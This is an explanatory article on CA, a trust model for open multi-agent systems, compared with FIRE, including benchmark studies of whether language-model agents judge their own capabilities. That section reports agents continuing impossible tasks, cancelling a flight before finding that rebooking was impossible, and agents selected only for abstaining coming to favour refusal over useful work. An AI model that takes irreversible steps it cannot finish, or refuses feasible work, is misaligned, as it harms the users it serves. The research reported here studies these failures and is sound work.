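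The translator reacts even more slowly if its successes were for different customers. After one success for each of 20 customers, the starting weight for the next newcomer is 0.65. If the translator then breaks down and keeps serving each new customer once, every failure adds one slightly lower weight to a growing list, so the average barely moves. The translator will fail almost 800 more customers before the average drops below 0.5. Repeat customers would bring the average down sooner, because each further failure lowers their own weights. CA v3, the 2025 version, avoids the problem by having a provider label itself bad after a single poor result.

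A designer who wants to keep the original formulas could cap the weight. With a cap of 0.7, six straight failures are enough to make a provider decline, however many successes came before them. Without a cap, the gap becomes so small after about 330 straight successes that standard double-precision arithmetic rounds all further changes to zero, and no number of failures will then lower the weight.

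### The success rate that the formulas require

Lygizou and Kalles describe the weight as the probability that the provider will complete the task successfully. The formulas don't produce such a probability. If a provider succeeds in a share p of its jobs, the gap shrinks in the long run when

p × ln(1 − α) + (1 − p) × ln(1 + β) < 0

With α = β = 0.1, this holds whenever p is above about 47.5%. The weight of any provider that keeps working and succeeds more often than this will eventually approach 1. For example, a translator that has succeeded in 60 of 100 contracts for the firm has a weight of about 0.96, provided that its weight never fell below the threshold.

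Raising the threshold does not fix this, because a weight that is heading for 1 will pass any threshold below 1 sooner or later. The required success rate depends on α and β. For a required rate p, the designer should set

β = (1 − α)^(−p/(1 − p)) − 1

The firm in the earlier example needed a success rate of two thirds to make hiring worthwhile. With α = 0.1, β has to be about 0.235 so that one failure cancels two successes. For a required rate of 90%, β has to be about 1.58 so that one failure cancels nine successes.

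These long-run rates apply only to a provider that keeps accepting work. Once its weight falls below the threshold, the provider declines work and gets no new feedback, so the weight stays the same unless the provider does well at an easier task. A newcomer's weight starts at the threshold, and failing the first job lowers it to 0.45. With the original settings and no easier tasks, a translator that succeeds nine times in ten has about an 11% chance of eventually declining all further work from a customer, usually after the first contract. For a translator that succeeds two times in three, the chance is about one half. Under these formulas, early failures are therefore much more likely to make a provider stop accepting work than failures after a long record.

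A small change to the failure formula makes the weight track the success rate:

failure: new weight = w − βw

If α and β are equal, each success now moves the weight a tenth of the way towards 1, and each failure moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. At a success rate p, the expected rise is p × α(1 − w) and the expected fall is (1 − p) × αw. The two balance when w = p, so the average weight settles at the success rate. The table compares this formula with the original one, using a threshold of 0.5 and a provider that starts at 0.5:

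| Failure formula | Straight failures needed to make a provider decline after 20 successes | Long-run weight at a 60% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| w − β(1 − w), β = 0.1 | 23 | approaches 1 |
| w − β(1 − w), β = 0.235 | 10 | falls below the threshold |
| w − βw, β = 0.1 | 6 | averages 0.6 |

With the changed formula, a designer who wants a success rate of two thirds can set the threshold to two thirds. The starting weight must then be at least as high, or no newcomer will ever take a job. The weight also fluctuates, typically by about 0.1 for a translator with a true success rate of 75%, so it will often dip below two thirds and stay there, because the translator then takes no jobs and gets no new feedback. A smaller α reduces the fluctuations but makes the weight slower to respond to real changes. Alternatively, a provider below the threshold could accept an occasional low-stakes job, which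 would give it fresh feedback at little risk to the consumer.

### The case for provider-side decisions

One advantage of CA is that a provider keeps its record when it moves to a new marketplace. Reputation usually stays within the marketplace or network that collected it, so a provider that moves has to start again. In CA, a translator that joins a new marketplace brings its weights and can estimate its chances on the first request. FIRE's signed references can travel too, but strangers have to believe them, whereas a translator uses its weights only to make its own decisions. The record is useful only if the new marketplace describes tasks in the same way, so that a GOOD contract is about as demanding in both places. A provider that is new to the work has no record and, as Lygizou and Kalles point out, must learn from scratch.

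CA also needs few kinds of messages. The consumer sends requests and feedback, and never has to search for witnesses. This matters most for small battery-powered devices, which use more energy communicating than computing. How many messages CA saves, however, depends on the network. If the firm's agent goes through all five quality levels with six translators in range, the translators receive 30 copies of the request in total. That takes five transmissions on a radio network, but could take 30 separate messages over the internet. Each translator also stores a connection for every request it receives, including those it declines. A provider of one service with 500 consumers may end up storing 2,500 weights, one for each combination of consumer and quality level. Lygizou and Kalles acknowledge that they have yet to analyse the model's computing and storage needs or test how it scales to larger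 networks.

CA uses no witness reports, so false ones cannot affect it and consumers do not have to tell one another what they think of a provider. The provider still learns who sent each rating and what the job was, and Lygizou and Kalles accept that this feedback needs protection.

A broadcast also reaches providers that the consumer has never heard of. If one translator is overloaded or offline, another can take the job. Each translator also knows its own current workload, which past ratings would not show. Lygizou and Kalles therefore see CA as a good fit for networks in which nearby devices share computing power, sensor readings or even battery charge. Such devices come and go quickly, and it may not matter which neighbour charges a device, though it matters much more who translates a firm's binding contract.

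### What CA requires of providers and consumers

These advantages depend on incapable providers declining requests. Suppose half the translators are capable and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are incapable and succeed 20% of the time. If all of them accept every request and are equally quick, the firm has a 55% chance of getting a good translation. If all the incapable ones decline, the chance is 90%. To reach the two thirds that the firm needs, at least half of the incapable translators must decline. A mechanism can therefore still work when some providers overestimate themselves, but not when most of the incapable ones accept every request.

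Lygizou and Kalles meet this condition by assuming that providers are honest. A malicious translator that skips the threshold check might well be faster than an honest competitor that goes through its list. A bad rating would only change a weight that the malicious translator ignores. An incapable translator that follows the rules is less dangerous, but it must do at least one job badly before it has evidence of its limits.

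The consumer has to judge the result correctly as well as report it truthfully. If the firm's agent can't read Georgian and rates a fluent but inaccurate translation as a success, the translator's weight rises and the translator will make the same mistake for the next customer. The consumer's own ratings in FIRE have the same weakness, but in CA the mistaken rating is the provider's main evidence about its ability. It also affects how the provider responds to new customers, through the average.

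A consumer also can't tell the provider how much is at stake. The firm needed a two-thirds chance of success for a contract but only one sixth for a newsletter, while CA applies the same threshold to both. Asking for higher quality changes what counts as success, but not how sure the provider has to be of achieving it. A designer could let consumers state a minimum probability of success in their requests, and the provider would use it as its threshold. This would make sense only if the weight tracked the success rate, as it does under the changed formula.

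### Letting the consumer choose among volunteers

A consumer can keep the benefits of broadcasting a request and still choose the provider if providers only volunteer. *ConTrust* (Latif, 2022) proposed this arrangement for the Social Internet of Things, a network of connected devices that form relationships based on, for example, a shared owner or location. Before volunteering, each provider considers whether it can do the job and what it stands to gain. The consumer then scores each volunteer with a weighted sum of its capability, its commitment and feedback about its past work, and selects one.

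In CA, a volunteer with a weight of 0.51 can beat one with 0.95 by being quicker. ConTrust removes this advantage because the consumer compares the volunteers before any of them starts. The consumer can also pass over a translator that cheated it last month, which CA doesn't allow. However, the consumer has to exchange more messages with the providers and needs evidence about the volunteers. A consumer that has just joined the network lacks this evidence, as a newcomer using FIRE does, though it has fewer candidates to compare.

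*Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017) also treats trust as two-sided, defining it as a process in which the consumer and the provider evaluate each other before the consumer delegates a task. Under this definition, a translator may be able to do a job and still have good reason to refuse it, for instance because the customer often doesn't pay. A refusal in such a system is therefore weaker evidence of incapacity than in CA, where a low weight is supposed to be the only reason to decline.

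A designer could combine the two models already described by having providers use CA's weights to decide whether to volunteer, and consumers use FIRE's trust values to choose among the volunteers. Each volunteer could also send its weight with its offer, which would be useful because the weight summarises more experience than most consumers have. But this would give providers a reason to inflate their weights, which they don't have while the weights stay private.

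## How a provider learns that it cannot do a task

CA protects consumers only if incapable providers decline work, and an inexperienced provider has to learn what it cannot do by failing. The number of customers it harms before it learns this depends on the algorithm. Lygizou and Kalles define a provider as having learned its incapability when it gives a new connection for the task a starting weight below the threshold. It then declines the task even for a customer it has never served.

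The definition describes the provider's behaviour, and "incapable" here means unable to succeed every time. A translator that succeeds nine times in ten can therefore meet the definition after an unlucky start.

### A bad provider at five quality levels

Lygizou and Kalles follow one bad provider, whose results all lie between −10 and 0, through requests at each quality level under CA v2. Suppose the provider is a translator with no experience, and each customer in a series makes one request. The threshold is 0.5, and α and β are both 0.1.

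A PERFECT request needs a result of 10. The translator's connection to the first customer starts with a weight of 0.5. The translator takes the job and fails, which lowers the weight to 0.45. When a second customer asks, the new connection starts at the average of the translator's existing weights, which is 0.45, so the translator declines.

The translator does no work for any later customer either, which Lygizou and Kalles prove by induction as their Proposition 1. Suppose the translator has n connections for the task, all with a weight of 0.45. The next connection starts at their average, (n × 0.45)/n, which is 0.45. Since this is below the threshold, the translator does no work, receives no feedback and doesn't change the weight. It now has n + 1 connections at 0.45, and the same step applies to the next customer. The proof assumes that the translator's ability doesn't change.

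A GOOD request needs at least 5, so one failure is again enough. The translator still has to fail on a GOOD request because it keeps separate weights for PERFECT and GOOD, and the first failure lowered only the PERFECT weight.

At the OK level, which needs at least 0, the translator may get lucky. If its first result is exactly 0, the weights develop as follows:

| Customer | Result | Weight after the job | Average of all weights |
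|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Failure | 0.505 | 0.5275 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.48025 | 0.51175 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.462925 | 0.4995 |

Each new connection starts at the average in the row above. The average drops below 0.5 only after the third failure, so the fifth customer is the first the translator turns away.

Lygizou and Kalles consider this lucky start unlikely, because 0 is the only result in the range that counts as a success. It is more likely in their simulations, where a bad provider's results vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 2. For example, a translator that averages −1 scores 0 or more on 31% of its jobs. If the averages of bad providers are spread evenly between −10 and 0, about 8% of their first OK jobs succeed.

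Harmful work can count as a success at the two lowest levels. A BAD request requires a result of only −5, which a translator averaging −3 achieves 84% of the time, so the translator's weight tends to rise even though its customers lose an average of three points per job. At the WORST level, no result counts as a failure, so the translator never learns to decline.

A bad provider therefore usually does three harmful jobs before it declines work at all three upper levels, and it may never stop working at the lower two. Lygizou and Kalles accept one harmful job as necessary to find out what a provider can do, and they designed CA v3 to avoid the others.

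### Trying harder tasks again

A provider that never returned to a task couldn't discover that it had improved. CA v2 therefore resets a weight to the threshold after a good enough result on an easier task, as it did for the translator that scored 6 on an OK contract. Lygizou and Kalles treat such a result as a sign that the provider has probably learned to do the harder task too.

The reset allows only one attempt, because a failure puts the weight back to 0.45. It also does little for newcomers, whose connections start at the average of all the weights. Suppose a translator has ten weights of 0.45 for GOOD contracts, and a software update then makes it excellent at Georgian. If an easier job resets one of the ten, that weight has to reach 0.95 before the average reaches 0.5, which takes 22 successes in a row for that customer. Until then, the translator will decline GOOD contracts from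 every newcomer, unless easier jobs for the other nine customers reset their weights too.

Under this rule, success at an easy task lets the provider accept harder ones again, but a terrible result on a PERFECT contract doesn't stop it from accepting a GOOD one.

### CA v3 and the self-applied label

Under CA v3, the provider checks the result after each job. If the result is zero or less, the provider labels itself bad. It then sets its weight to 0.45 for every request at the PERFECT, GOOD or OK level, even from a customer it has served well for years. A result above zero removes the label. The translator that lost the ability to translate Georgian after 20 successes would have failed 23 contracts in a row under CA v2, but under CA v3 it declines the second one.

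The label has no effect on BAD and WORST requests, because those levels allow negative results. A consumer that lowers its request that far can still lose up to 10 points. Extending the label to these levels would prevent this loss, but it would also remove the only work through which the provider could show that it had recovered. A translator could instead test itself on documents for which it already has a correct translation, without risk to customers.

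This description follows Lygizou and Kalles's preprint, in which each provider has a single label. In the published version, each provider has a separate label for each task, meaning each combination of service and quality level. A translator that scores −6 on a PERFECT contract therefore still accepts GOOD and OK contracts, and it declines all three levels only after three bad results.

Separate labels also make recovery harder. Only an OK job can remove the OK label, but a provider with that label declines OK jobs. The retry rule may raise the weight to 0.5, but the next OK request sets it back to 0.45. If a programmer follows the published pseudocode literally, the provider can lose the label only through requests already waiting in its list.

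The preprint avoids this problem because a good result at the BAD level removes the label and lets the retry rule work. However, its single label is too broad for a provider with several services, since one bad translation would make the provider decline newsletters too. One label per service, shared by all quality levels, would solve both problems.

### Errors in both directions

A provider that judges itself on very few results will sometimes be wrong. The calculations below show how often. Lygizou and Kalles did not publish them.

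Under CA v2, a translator that succeeds 90% of the time shuts out roughly one customer in ten because of early bad luck, if each connection is considered separately. Failing its first job of that kind for anyone is worse, because Proposition 1 then applies to it as it does to a bad provider, and every later connection starts at 0.45. If all six translators near the firm succeed 90% of the time, there is a 47% chance that at least one fails its first job and afterwards declines everybody.

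CA v3 makes different mistakes. A translator whose results average 1, with a standard deviation of 2, is slightly better than no translator, but it labels itself bad after 31% of its jobs. One that averages −2 does harm overall but fails to label itself bad after 16% of its jobs.

Both errors become rarer if the provider judges itself by a smoothed estimate:

new estimate = (1 − k) × old estimate + k × latest result

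The constant k is the weight of the latest result, and the provider has the label whenever the estimate is zero or less. CA v3 corresponds to k = 1. The table assumes normally distributed, independent results and a provider that keeps getting feedback:

| k | Provider averaging 1 has the label | Provider averaging −2 lacks the label | Jobs needed to notice a fall from +8 to −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
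| 1 (CA v3) | 31% | 16% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 2% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.1% | 4 |

With k = 0.2, customers lose 32 points before the provider notices its collapse, compared with 8 under CA v3. A smoothed estimate also takes longer to correct when it is wrong.

Lygizou and Kalles argue against smoothing on the grounds that behaviour changes at different speeds, so no fixed rate of forgetting suits every case. Smoothing does worst when a provider changes abruptly, such as when an attacker takes it over. But they suspect that CA v2 may suit long-established providers with stable abilities better than CA v3. A designer could combine the two approaches, so that a provider labels itself at once after a result of −5 or less and otherwise relies on the smoothed estimate. A translator averaging 1 would trigger the immediate label about once in 700 jobs, while one whose average had fallen to −8 would trigger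 it on 93% of jobs.

### Improving the service instead of declining

In CA, a provider can respond to a low weight only by turning work down. In trust establishment models, it can instead improve its service until consumers trust it. The provider works out what each consumer values, either from ratings or from whether the consumer comes back, and adjusts its work to suit. For example, it might translate faster for one consumer and more accurately for another.

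Suppose a translator charges 10 per contract. A single draft costs it 2 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a draft with a second check costs 4 and succeeds 90% of the time. If each customer returns until the first failure, the translator can expect 2.5 contracts per customer without the check, for a profit of 20, and 10 contracts with it, for a profit of 60. CA v2 doesn't give the translator a reason to add the check, because at a 60% success rate the translator's weights tend to rise towards 1 and it seems to be doing well.

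Extra effort won't help a translation provider whose model can't translate Georgian well. To find out whether effort would help, the provider can add a second check to some contracts and compare their ratings with those of the others. If the check doesn't improve the ratings, the provider should decline Georgian work until it has a better model.

### Whether language models can predict their own success

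A provider in CA learns that it can't do a task only by failing at it. An agent built on a language model could in principle read the request and estimate its chances first, which would spare the first customer a failed attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to succeed, and separately had it attempt the task. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were not generally better, but successive Claude models did improve.

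A second experiment put the models in much the same position as a provider in CA. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, which meant that accepting everything earned nothing on average, while perfect judgement earned $0.50 per contract offered. The model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Over 512 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

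Sonnet had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do. Caution was enough to raise its profit because the contracts it rated lowest were more likely than the others to fail. Even after repeated failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Their decisions to accept were roughly rational given those predictions, so the fault lay in the estimates, and a threshold offers little protection when a provider overestimates its chance of success.

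These two experiments had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, in which a model could have solved a short task before giving its estimate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 longer software tasks that required changes to several files. They asked for estimates before, during and after the work, from a separate agent running on the same model as the one that did it:

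| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the chance that a task the agent solved received a higher estimate than one it failed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than after it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution makes the reviewing agent more confident. When they told the agent to look for bugs, its overestimates shrank by up to 15 percentage points.

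A provider that receives ratings can use them to correct this kind of overconfidence. If it succeeds on 35% of the jobs for which it predicts about 73%, it can lower its estimate for those jobs to 35%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction of this kind reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success rates (calibration error) from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction doesn't change the order of the estimates, so discrimination, the ability to tell jobs it will complete from jobs it will fail, stays at 0.58. With a raw estimate of 73%, a provider would accept the contract from the firm that needs a two-thirds chance of success. After the correction, it would decline almost all such work, including most of the third that it would have done well. The corrected estimates are good enough for deciding whether to offer a kind of service at all, but not for choosing individual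 contracts.

A provider could also start a job and withdraw if it ran into trouble, but its doubts partway through are a poor guide to whether it will fail. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. In long search tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent with low confidence midway may still switch to a new line of search and succeed. The agent's stated confidence became much more informative only after its last change of direction, when withdrawing would save less work.

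### Whether they decline

A missing tool should be easier to notice than a missing skill. CA has a separate check for this, which requires a provider to have the access and resources for a job before it compares the weight with the threshold. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make this check in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*. They ran tasks with several models, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that about 94% of a sample were impossible.

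Cheng and colleagues told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. The models continued with between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model, but it continued with 54.6% of the impossible ones. Having one agent plan and another carry out the plan reduced the average rate of continuing with impossible tasks from 54.6% to 17.5%. A provider could therefore benefit from having a separate agent assess each request before work starts.

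A fair test of whether an agent knows when to stop must also include tasks it should accept, because an agent that always stops never wrongly continues. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory instruction. The agent should act on one task in each pair and hold back on the other. It must get both right to score, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%.

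Agents' ability to hold back was largely independent of their ability to do the tasks, so a consumer can't assume that a highly skilled provider will also know when to decline. Some agents recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled before discovering that the rebooking was impossible. For a provider in CA, this amounts to declining a contract after starting work on it. However, only some of the pairs involve a lack of means, so the overall score also reflects how well agents notice ambiguous or risky instructions.

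Models hardly ever decline a task unprompted when all they lack is skill. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested models on arithmetic puzzles of precisely adjustable difficulty, so that gaps in factual knowledge played no part. Without special instructions, only DeepSeek-V3.2 showed any doubt, and it did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Refusals did not rise as they should have when the puzzles became harder, and larger models were no better at recognising their limits.

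### Training models to judge themselves

Training can considerably improve a model's ability to judge whether it can do a task. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small open models choose, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice, they first had each model attempt every question five times. They then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched these results and penalise those that didn't.

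On mathematics questions, the macro F1 score of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, rose from 0.51 to 0.80, while its ability to solve the questions stayed the same. Macro F1 averages performance over the two choices, so a model can't score well by always making the same one. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce the correct choices directly, it kept only 13% of its solving ability. Because the same model judges and answers the questions, such training can make the old record of its abilities wrong.

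The reinforcement-trained model also responded to difficulty, choosing to attempt 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest in a separate mathematics set. In programming, its choices tracked its own success more closely than they tracked how hard the problems were for another model, which suggests that it had learned something about itself. The training carried over only partly from mathematics to programming. After training on mathematics alone, the model attempted 92% of 722 programming problems but could solve only about 68% on a single try.

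The standard for "can solve" was also lenient in mathematics, requiring only one correct answer in five attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt meets it 67% of the time. A provider that gets only one attempt at a contract should train with a stricter standard, such as four correct answers in five attempts.

Even so, consumers could gain from a provider that passes some tasks to a more capable one. Qwen3-4B answered 69% of the mathematics questions correctly on its own, and a much larger model answered 86%. Together they answered 80% correctly when the small model chose which questions to pass on, compared with 72% when it passed on the same number at random. The reward has to be designed carefully, because a provider that learns only to refuse is useless. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) finds that selecting agents only for their abstentions favours refusal at the expense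 of useful work, compared with also rewarding them for solving feasible tasks.

A model's judgement of its limits can also help it overcome them, as a provider in a trust establishment model would try to do. Yang and colleagues used this judgement to select medical exam questions for further training, favouring those the model was likely to hand off. Training on a tenth of the 50,000 available questions raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42% to about 56%, while training on all of them raised it only to 48%. The gain was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B, which improved from 40% to 45%.

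## Testing selection when agents join, leave and change

In FIRE, consumers hold most of the knowledge about providers, while in CA the providers hold it. An open system loses some knowledge whenever an agent leaves, so the two models should perform poorly under different conditions. Lygizou and Kalles ran three sets of simulations to identify those conditions.

### The testbed

Lygizou and Kalles rebuilt the simulated world that Huynh and colleagues had designed for FIRE, again with 500 consumers and 100 providers of a single service:

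| Provider type | Number | Average gain to the consumer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 5 to 10 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 0 to 5 | 2 |
| Intermittent | 5 | Random results from −5 to 5 | n/a |
| Bad | 45 | −10 to 0 | 2 |

A consumer that picks at random should average about −0.5, assuming that averages are spread evenly within each range.

A simulation lasts 500 rounds by default. Each consumer has a fixed probability, between 25% and 100%, of needing the service in any round, so a typical consumer makes about 310 purchases. To simulate turnover, the program replaces a random number of agents after each round, up to a set maximum, while keeping the mix of types the same. A turnover of 10% therefore means that the program replaces at most 10% of agents after each round.

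For each interaction (the first, the second and so on), Lygizou and Kalles averaged each group's utility gain over 10 to 30 runs and compared the groups with a t-test at 95% confidence. When there is no real difference, such a test still shows a significant one about 5% of the time, or about 25 times in 500 interactions. A lead is therefore good evidence of a real difference only if it lasts for many interactions in a row.

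The later interactions also come from few consumers, because only about 5% need the service often enough to make a 480th purchase within 500 rounds.

### CA v2 against FIRE

The 2024 comparison used CA v2 and changed one or two conditions at a time:

| Condition | Which model did better |
|---|---|
| No change | FIRE for 38 interactions, then CA |
| Provider turnover of 2% | FIRE for 41 interactions, then CA |
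| Provider turnover of 5% or 10% | FIRE |
| Consumer turnover of 2%, 5% or 10% | CA from the first interaction |
| Provider turnover of 2% and consumer turnover of 5% | CA throughout |
| Both turnovers at 10% | CA at first, then FIRE |
| Providers' averages drift by up to 1 point | FIRE at first, then CA, then FIRE again after 285 interactions |
| Providers switch to a different type | FIRE throughout |

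When nothing changed, CA settled at around 6 while FIRE kept improving. FIRE seemed about to retake the lead after interaction 480, but Lygizou and Kalles say only a longer simulation could confirm this.

As provider turnover rose from 2% to 10%, CA lost about 4 units and FIRE about 1. If one of the firm's six translators leaves, an agent using FIRE still has its ratings of the other five and can hire the best of them. The replacement gets work only if the agent explores. In CA, the departing translator takes its weights with it. Its replacement starts at the threshold and accepts requests immediately, even if it is incapable.

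Lygizou and Kalles attribute CA's loss to these bad newcomers, which have to learn their limits from scratch. But one harmful job per newcomer at each of the three upper quality levels would not account for a loss of 4 units. Even if ten providers were replaced every round and half the newcomers were harmful, their 15 bad jobs would make up only about 5% of all jobs and lower the average gain by about half a unit.

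Two features of the algorithm may explain the larger loss, though Lygizou and Kalles did not test either. First, a provider sets a connection's starting weight when the request arrives. If thirty consumers send requests in the same round, a newcomer may set all thirty weights to 0.5 before finishing its first job, then fail all thirty consumers. Second, newcomers get the first chance to take jobs. Every consumer begins by requesting PERFECT, which the average good provider achieves on only about 8% of jobs. Experienced providers have mostly learned to decline these requests, so mainly newcomers accept them, and half of the newcomers are harmful.

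Consumer turnover has the opposite effect. A consumer that leaves a system using FIRE takes its ratings with it, so other consumers lose a witness. Its replacement has no ratings and finds fewer witnesses to ask, so it relies more on the references that providers keep. In CA, providers keep the weights they built up with former customers and use the average to decide whether to serve new ones.

CA's results on early interactions improved as consumer turnover rose. With higher turnover, more consumers have their first interaction late in the simulation, after providers have learned their limits, and this raises the average for first interactions. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that turnover makes the service better.

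Early interactions matter more when consumers leave sooner. If turnover averages half its 10% maximum, a consumer stays for about 20 rounds and makes about 12 purchases. In such a system, how well a model performs over the first dozen interactions matters much more than which model leads after 400.

When providers switch type, both models' knowledge goes out of date even though nobody leaves. With a 2% chance of each provider switching per round, FIRE averaged 3.15 and CA 2.64. FIRE adapts sooner because it discounts old ratings, while a CA v2 provider with a long run of successes is slow to start declining work.

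Huynh and colleagues had reported a gain of about 4 for FIRE at the same switching rate. The figures are not strictly comparable, because an average over all interactions includes the poor early ones. Still, researchers who reimplement a model for comparison should check that their version reproduces the published results.

### What CA v3 improved

In 2025, Lygizou and Kalles ran 14 experiments comparing CA v3 with CA v2 and FIRE. In CA v3, a provider labels itself bad after a result of zero or less. CA v3's biggest gain came when providers switched type. It did about 2 units better than CA v2 throughout and beat FIRE on every interaction except the first.

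CA v3 also handled provider turnover better. As turnover rose from 2% to 10%, it lost about 2 units instead of 4 and stayed ahead of FIRE. FIRE led again when turnover reached 30%. If turnover averages half that maximum, a provider stays for fewer than seven rounds on average. Turnover that fast is unlikely in a market for translators but might occur in a network of passing phones.

The improvement was largest in the first interactions. This is easier to explain if each simulated provider had a single label, as in the preprint, than if it had a separate label for each task, as in the published version. Anyone repeating the experiments would need to find out which labelling the simulation used.

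FIRE remained better on the first interaction when nothing changed, when performance drifted, when providers switched type, when consumers moved around, and when providers moved around. This result matters more than results from later interactions to a consumer that expects to buy only once. CA v2 slightly beat CA v3 on the first interaction when consumer turnover was 10%. Lygizou and Kalles suggest that CA v2's providers had by then been in the system long enough to judge themselves well from their accumulated weights.

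The final experiment combined all the changes, and CA v3 beat both other models on every interaction. However, provider turnover in this experiment was only 2%. The result therefore shows that CA v3 can handle several moderate changes at once, but not that it can handle the rapid provider turnover under which FIRE did better.

### A consumer that switches between the models

Neither model is best in all conditions, so a consumer might gain by detecting its conditions and choosing the model that suits them. Lygizou and Kalles built such a consumer using deep Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards how much each action is worth in each situation. In each round, the consumer either broadcasts its task under CA v2 or picks a provider with FIRE, and its reward is the utility gain.

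Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of an action as follows:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + 0.95 × best value in the next situation − old value)

The factor 0.95 makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the consumer values broadcasting at 50, broadcasts, and gains 6. If its best option in the next situation has a value of 52, the expression in brackets is 6 + 49.4 − 50, or 5.4. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of broadcasting rises to about 51.6. Deep Q-learning estimates these values with a neural network, which here has nine inputs, six hidden units and two outputs, one for each action.

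The nine inputs are features that a consumer can compute without knowing the true turnover rates:

| Feature | How the consumer computes it |
|---|---|
| New providers nearby | Share of nearby providers that were not nearby in the previous round |
| New providers nearby, smoothed | Average of the feature above over ten rounds |
| Providers without a track record | Share of nearby providers with no trust value, or one based only on references |
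| Providers without a track record, smoothed | Average of the feature above over ten rounds |
| Whether the consumer is new | 1 if it has no rating of any nearby provider, otherwise 0 |
| New witnesses | Share of the acquaintances it asks that return no ratings |
| New witnesses, smoothed | Average of the feature above over ten rounds |
| Change in performance | Average gap between the gain that the trust value predicted and the actual gain |
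| Whether the consumer has moved | 1 if its position has changed since the previous round, otherwise 0 |

Lygizou and Kalles ran 18 experiments: one with no change, ten with a single change, six with combinations of changes, and one in which the changes varied during the simulation. In most of them, the switching consumer did better than the worse model but not as well as the better one. They take this as evidence that it learned when to use each model, but they did not compare it with a consumer that chose a model at random every round, which would usually also score between the two.

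The better evidence comes from two experiments in which the switching consumer beat both models. One combined provider turnover of 2% with consumer turnover of 5%, and the other added moving consumers. Lygizou and Kalles explain that conditions vary from place to place, and a consumer limited to one model cannot adapt to them. A consumer that has just arrived can broadcast its task, while an established one surrounded by new providers can rely on its ratings.

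In the experiment with varying changes, the switching consumer favoured CA at first. It maintained its gains when rapid provider turnover hurt CA, then returned to CA when only the consumer population changed.

With both turnovers at 10%, the switching consumer no longer beat both models. Lygizou and Kalles have no firm explanation, but they suspect that consumers leave before they have learned enough, since each newcomer starts with an untrained network. A designer could avoid this by giving newcomers a trained network.

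They also suggest that the consumer may explore too much, because it picks an action at random 5% of the time. Exploration can explain only a small part of its shortfall. When the consumer chooses randomly between two models, it picks the worse one half the time, so exploration lowers its average result by about 0.1 units even when the models differ by 4.

Switching is also less useful now that CA v3 beats FIRE in most of these conditions. It may still be worthwhile where provider turnover is sometimes very high, if the consumer has the computing resources for it.

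### What the tests leave out

All the agents in these simulations are honest, so the only bad providers are incapable ones. This assumption favours CA, which relies on providers to decline work. A malicious provider could accept the PERFECT requests that honest providers learn to decline, and keep accepting them indefinitely.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that consumers in open environments can judge other agents only by their behaviour, which is easy to manipulate. The simulated providers, however, change at random and never try to mislead anyone.

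The simulations also have only one service, so they cannot show whether a mechanism sends legal and medical translations to the right providers. The only model used for comparison is FIRE, from 2006. Lygizou and Kalles acknowledge that they have not tested larger numbers of agents or measured precision and recall, two standard measures of classification.

Precision is the share of accepted providers that are reliable, and recall is the share of reliable providers that the mechanism accepts. Suppose three of the firm's six translators are reliable, with an average gain of 8, and the other three are harmful. One mechanism accepts all three reliable translators, another accepts only one of them, and neither accepts a harmful one:

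| Mechanism | Average gain | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts three reliable translators | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts one reliable translator | 8 | 100% | 33% |

The average gain doesn't show that the second mechanism has shut out two reliable translators. Lygizou and Kalles describe no limit on how many consumers a provider can serve in a round, so shutting out good providers may barely reduce the simulated consumers' gains. In a real market, the firm might have to wait for the one accepted translator, and would have no replacement if that translator went offline. CA v2 can wrongly shut out a capable provider that fails its first job.

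An average can also hide occasional large losses. A mean gain of 6 could come from ten contracts that each earn 6, or from nine that earn about 7.8 and one that loses 10. The second pattern may be unacceptable to a firm that cannot afford the penalty for a failed contract.

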